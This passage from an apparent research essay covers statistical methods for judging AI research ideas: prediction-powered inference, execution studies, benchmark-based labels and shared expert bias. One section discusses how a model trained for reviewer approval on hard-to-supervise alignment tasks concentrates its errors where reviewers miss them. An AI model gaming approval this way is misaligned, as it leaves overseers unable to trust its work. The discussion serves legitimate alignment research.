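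Accounting for this loss changed a conclusion in Si and colleagues' study of executed ideas, where 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of 43 projects. When the team treated each review as independent, human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. When they averaged each project's reviews and compared the 43 averages, no difference was significant. If two reviews of the same project had a correlation of 0.3, the 181 reviews carried about as much information as 92 independent ones. Adding more reviews of the same projects could not have raised that number above 143 (43 divided by 0.3).

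The ten-point margin on TASTE scores is about twice the standard error for 92 pairs, which is 0.5/√92, or 5.2 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider because some proposals appear in several pairs. Halving the margin would take about four times as many pairs.

### Adding machine labels without their bias

Machine verdicts cost almost nothing, but a project that simply added them to the expert ones would add the judge's bias too. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to measure that bias and subtract it:

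$$\text{estimate} = \text{machine rate}_{\text{extra pairs}} + \left(\text{expert rate} - \text{machine rate}\right)_{\text{expert-labelled pairs}}$$

Suppose a machine judge prefers the trained policy's plan on 80% of 2,000 goals that no expert has seen. On another 100 goals that experts have also judged, the machine prefers the trained policy's plan on 78% and the experts prefer it on 64%. The judge is therefore 14 points too favourable, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 14 = 66%. The correction works for a bias of any size, as long as the 100 goals are a random sample from the same source and the judge has not seen the experts' labels for them.

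Even with 2,000 machine verdicts added, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the experts alone. If the judge and the experts disagree on 26 of the 100 goals, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 9.8 points, while the experts' 64% has a margin of 9.4. A later version of the method fixes this by giving the machine verdicts less weight when they predict the experts' verdicts poorly. Here the best weight is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 65% with a margin of 8.6 points.

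With the best weight and plenty of machine verdicts, n expert labels are worth n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the machine's and the experts' verdicts on the same pairs:

| Correlation r | Value of 100 expert labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Goel and colleagues' panel of three frontier models had a kappa of 0.297 with the expert majority, so its r was probably about 0.3. Such a panel would save a project about a tenth of its expert labels. Prediction-powered inference is a safe way to use a machine judge, but it won't save many expert hours until judges agree with experts much more often on individual pairs.

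The method also corrects the estimate only towards the experts' opinion, so if the experts are wrong about which plans are better, the corrected estimate is wrong too.

### What changed when people ran the experiments

The most direct test of expert opinion about ideas is still Si and colleagues' execution study. These are its scores on all four measures:

| Average score out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
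|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. Because the AI ideas started well ahead, their effectiveness score fell by 1.8 points more than that of the human ideas, although they finished only 0.7 points behind. The 1.8-point difference is large enough to be clear even with 43 projects.

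Failed experiments can't fully explain the drop. Novelty scores for the AI ideas fell by a point, although running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps the full papers showed that the methods were close to existing work, or disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinions of everything else. Either way, a blind comparison of plans before execution would have favoured the wrong group, or at best a group with no real advantage. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were negatively correlated.

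Executing ideas is far too slow to be a routine check. The 43 projects took more than 4,400 hours, and detecting a true win rate of 60% would take 194 pairs, or 388 projects and nearly 40,000 hours. Prediction-powered inference, which would combine reliable results from a few executed ideas with faster expert ratings, would save little of that time because the ratings predicted outcomes too weakly to replace many experiments.

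### Labels from published results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs from experimental results in published papers. Each pair is two methods compared in the same paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. Both were tested on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the method that did better on most of them. The team summarized each method without its results and, if the method came from an earlier paper, based the summary on that paper. In every test pair, at least one method was newer than the model's training data. Students checked the test pairs, but not the training pairs, against the papers. The error rate they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth.

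GPT-4.1 with a literature search chose the winner in 51.9% of test pairs. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 pairs raised this to 77%. Training the model to write out its reasoning first did not help, much as Gong and colleagues found with journal tiers.

The team also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 harder pairs, with five researchers on each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. The study shows more clearly that the experts did no better than guessing, although with 45 pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 64%.

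Individual researchers agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the consistency of conference reviewing. But each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would each agree with it 69% of the time. The small amount of extra agreement did not make the majority vote accurate. Some of it may have come from a shared bias towards mathematical methods, since the experts often chose the more mathematical method when it was the worse one.

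The pairs are a good source of training labels for whether one method beats another on benchmarks. But nearly every method in them was good enough to publish, so, like peer reviews, they include few low-quality examples. The test closest to judging a new policy's ideas used 33 unpublished ideas from the execution study, each paired with its baseline. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), but that is too small a sample to rule out guessing.

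Other projects get similar labels from other sources. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards. Its fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models, though errors in the leaderboards carry over into the labels. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) starts from points where an AI agent had to choose between two directions. Both branches run to completion, and the one with the better test results or research scores counts as the right choice. This requires computing time but no expert time. *Tampered ML* (2026) points out that running both versions may be the only way to settle certain questions of experimental design.

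### Scoring a researcher by the compute it needs

A project can also skip judging plans and measure how well a policy does research when it sees the results of its experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing pre-training data. The model under test designs each experiment, and a second model, the same one for every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100 GPU or five days have passed. The final score is measured on a test set that the model never sees.

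The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt needed 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem with the same coding model and budget. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. It cost about $280 per run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

The 95% interval for that multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each model made six attempts at each problem. More attempts would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few problems. Having few problems also limits before-and-after checks. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be luck. A project would have to write its own problems, because these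 are kept private so that they stay out of training data. Each took about 30 hours to design and build.

Good experimental judgement in this sense differs from good judgement about proposals. Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance on TASTE, yet its multiplier on four of the *TasteVal* problems was 1.12, about level with the experts. *TasteVal*'s problems come ready-made, with a clear score and quick feedback, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. When the team hid the scoring method on those four problems, the multiplier fell to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions the team classified contained a component the model had invented.

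The experts were also better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Errors that experts share

No safe experiment can settle some research questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far tests on today's models show that a more capable model will be safe. On such tasks, human approval does not show that the work is correct, and a model trained to win approval will concentrate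 its errors where reviewers miss them.

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that the experts share. Suppose that experts overrate elaborate plans, and training has made a policy's plans more elaborate but worse. The trained plan is better for only 45% of goals, but the experts pick it 60% of the time. With 194 comparisons, the researchers have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement, and with 500 the chance is over 99%. The extra labels make them more confident that training worked, even though it made the plans worse.

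Shared errors also weaken a large body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rest on the same theory of how models behave. If the papers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for shared experts, the ten are worth fewer than two independent papers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research because the same model, or closely related ones, would produce much of it.

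They accept that science usually recovers from poor judgement because later experiments expose the mistakes. Their argument is therefore weaker for most machine-learning research, where a bad plan wastes some computing time, and strongest where acting on an unnoticed mistake could cause a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* likewise says that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes provide safe feedback.

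One commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* replied that people will notice that AI-written research is unreliable and trust it less. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, so the main harm would be lost productivity. This is plausible for people reading finished research. It is less reassuring for training, because GRPO updates the model using every score, and a developer who distrusts the scores in general still doesn't know which ones to correct.

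Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that engineers can measure part of the problem by listing the situations that matter and checking how many the tests covered. The commenter conceded that this doesn't show whether a test measures the right thing, or how to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took a more optimistic view in an earlier essay, *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that much alignment research already has usable measures of progress, and that models can make up for weak taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. He adds that judgements of taste take up only a small part of his team's time. A reader objected that researchers make such judgements throughout their work, even when deciding what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can check them separately.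 Repeating a result also won't expose a design flaw that every repetition shares.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, accept the warning and keep to problems that benchmarks can score. Their AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over, so a single objective score can still mislead. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues caution that each method was the best of about 150, which inflates its score just as picking the best of ten checkpoints does.

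Where no benchmark or experiment can answer the question, a project still has to rely on experts, and their errors should be as independent of the model's as possible. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people who had help from a model made errors more like that model's. Experts in a final check should therefore work without AI assistance, even if that makes each comparison slower.
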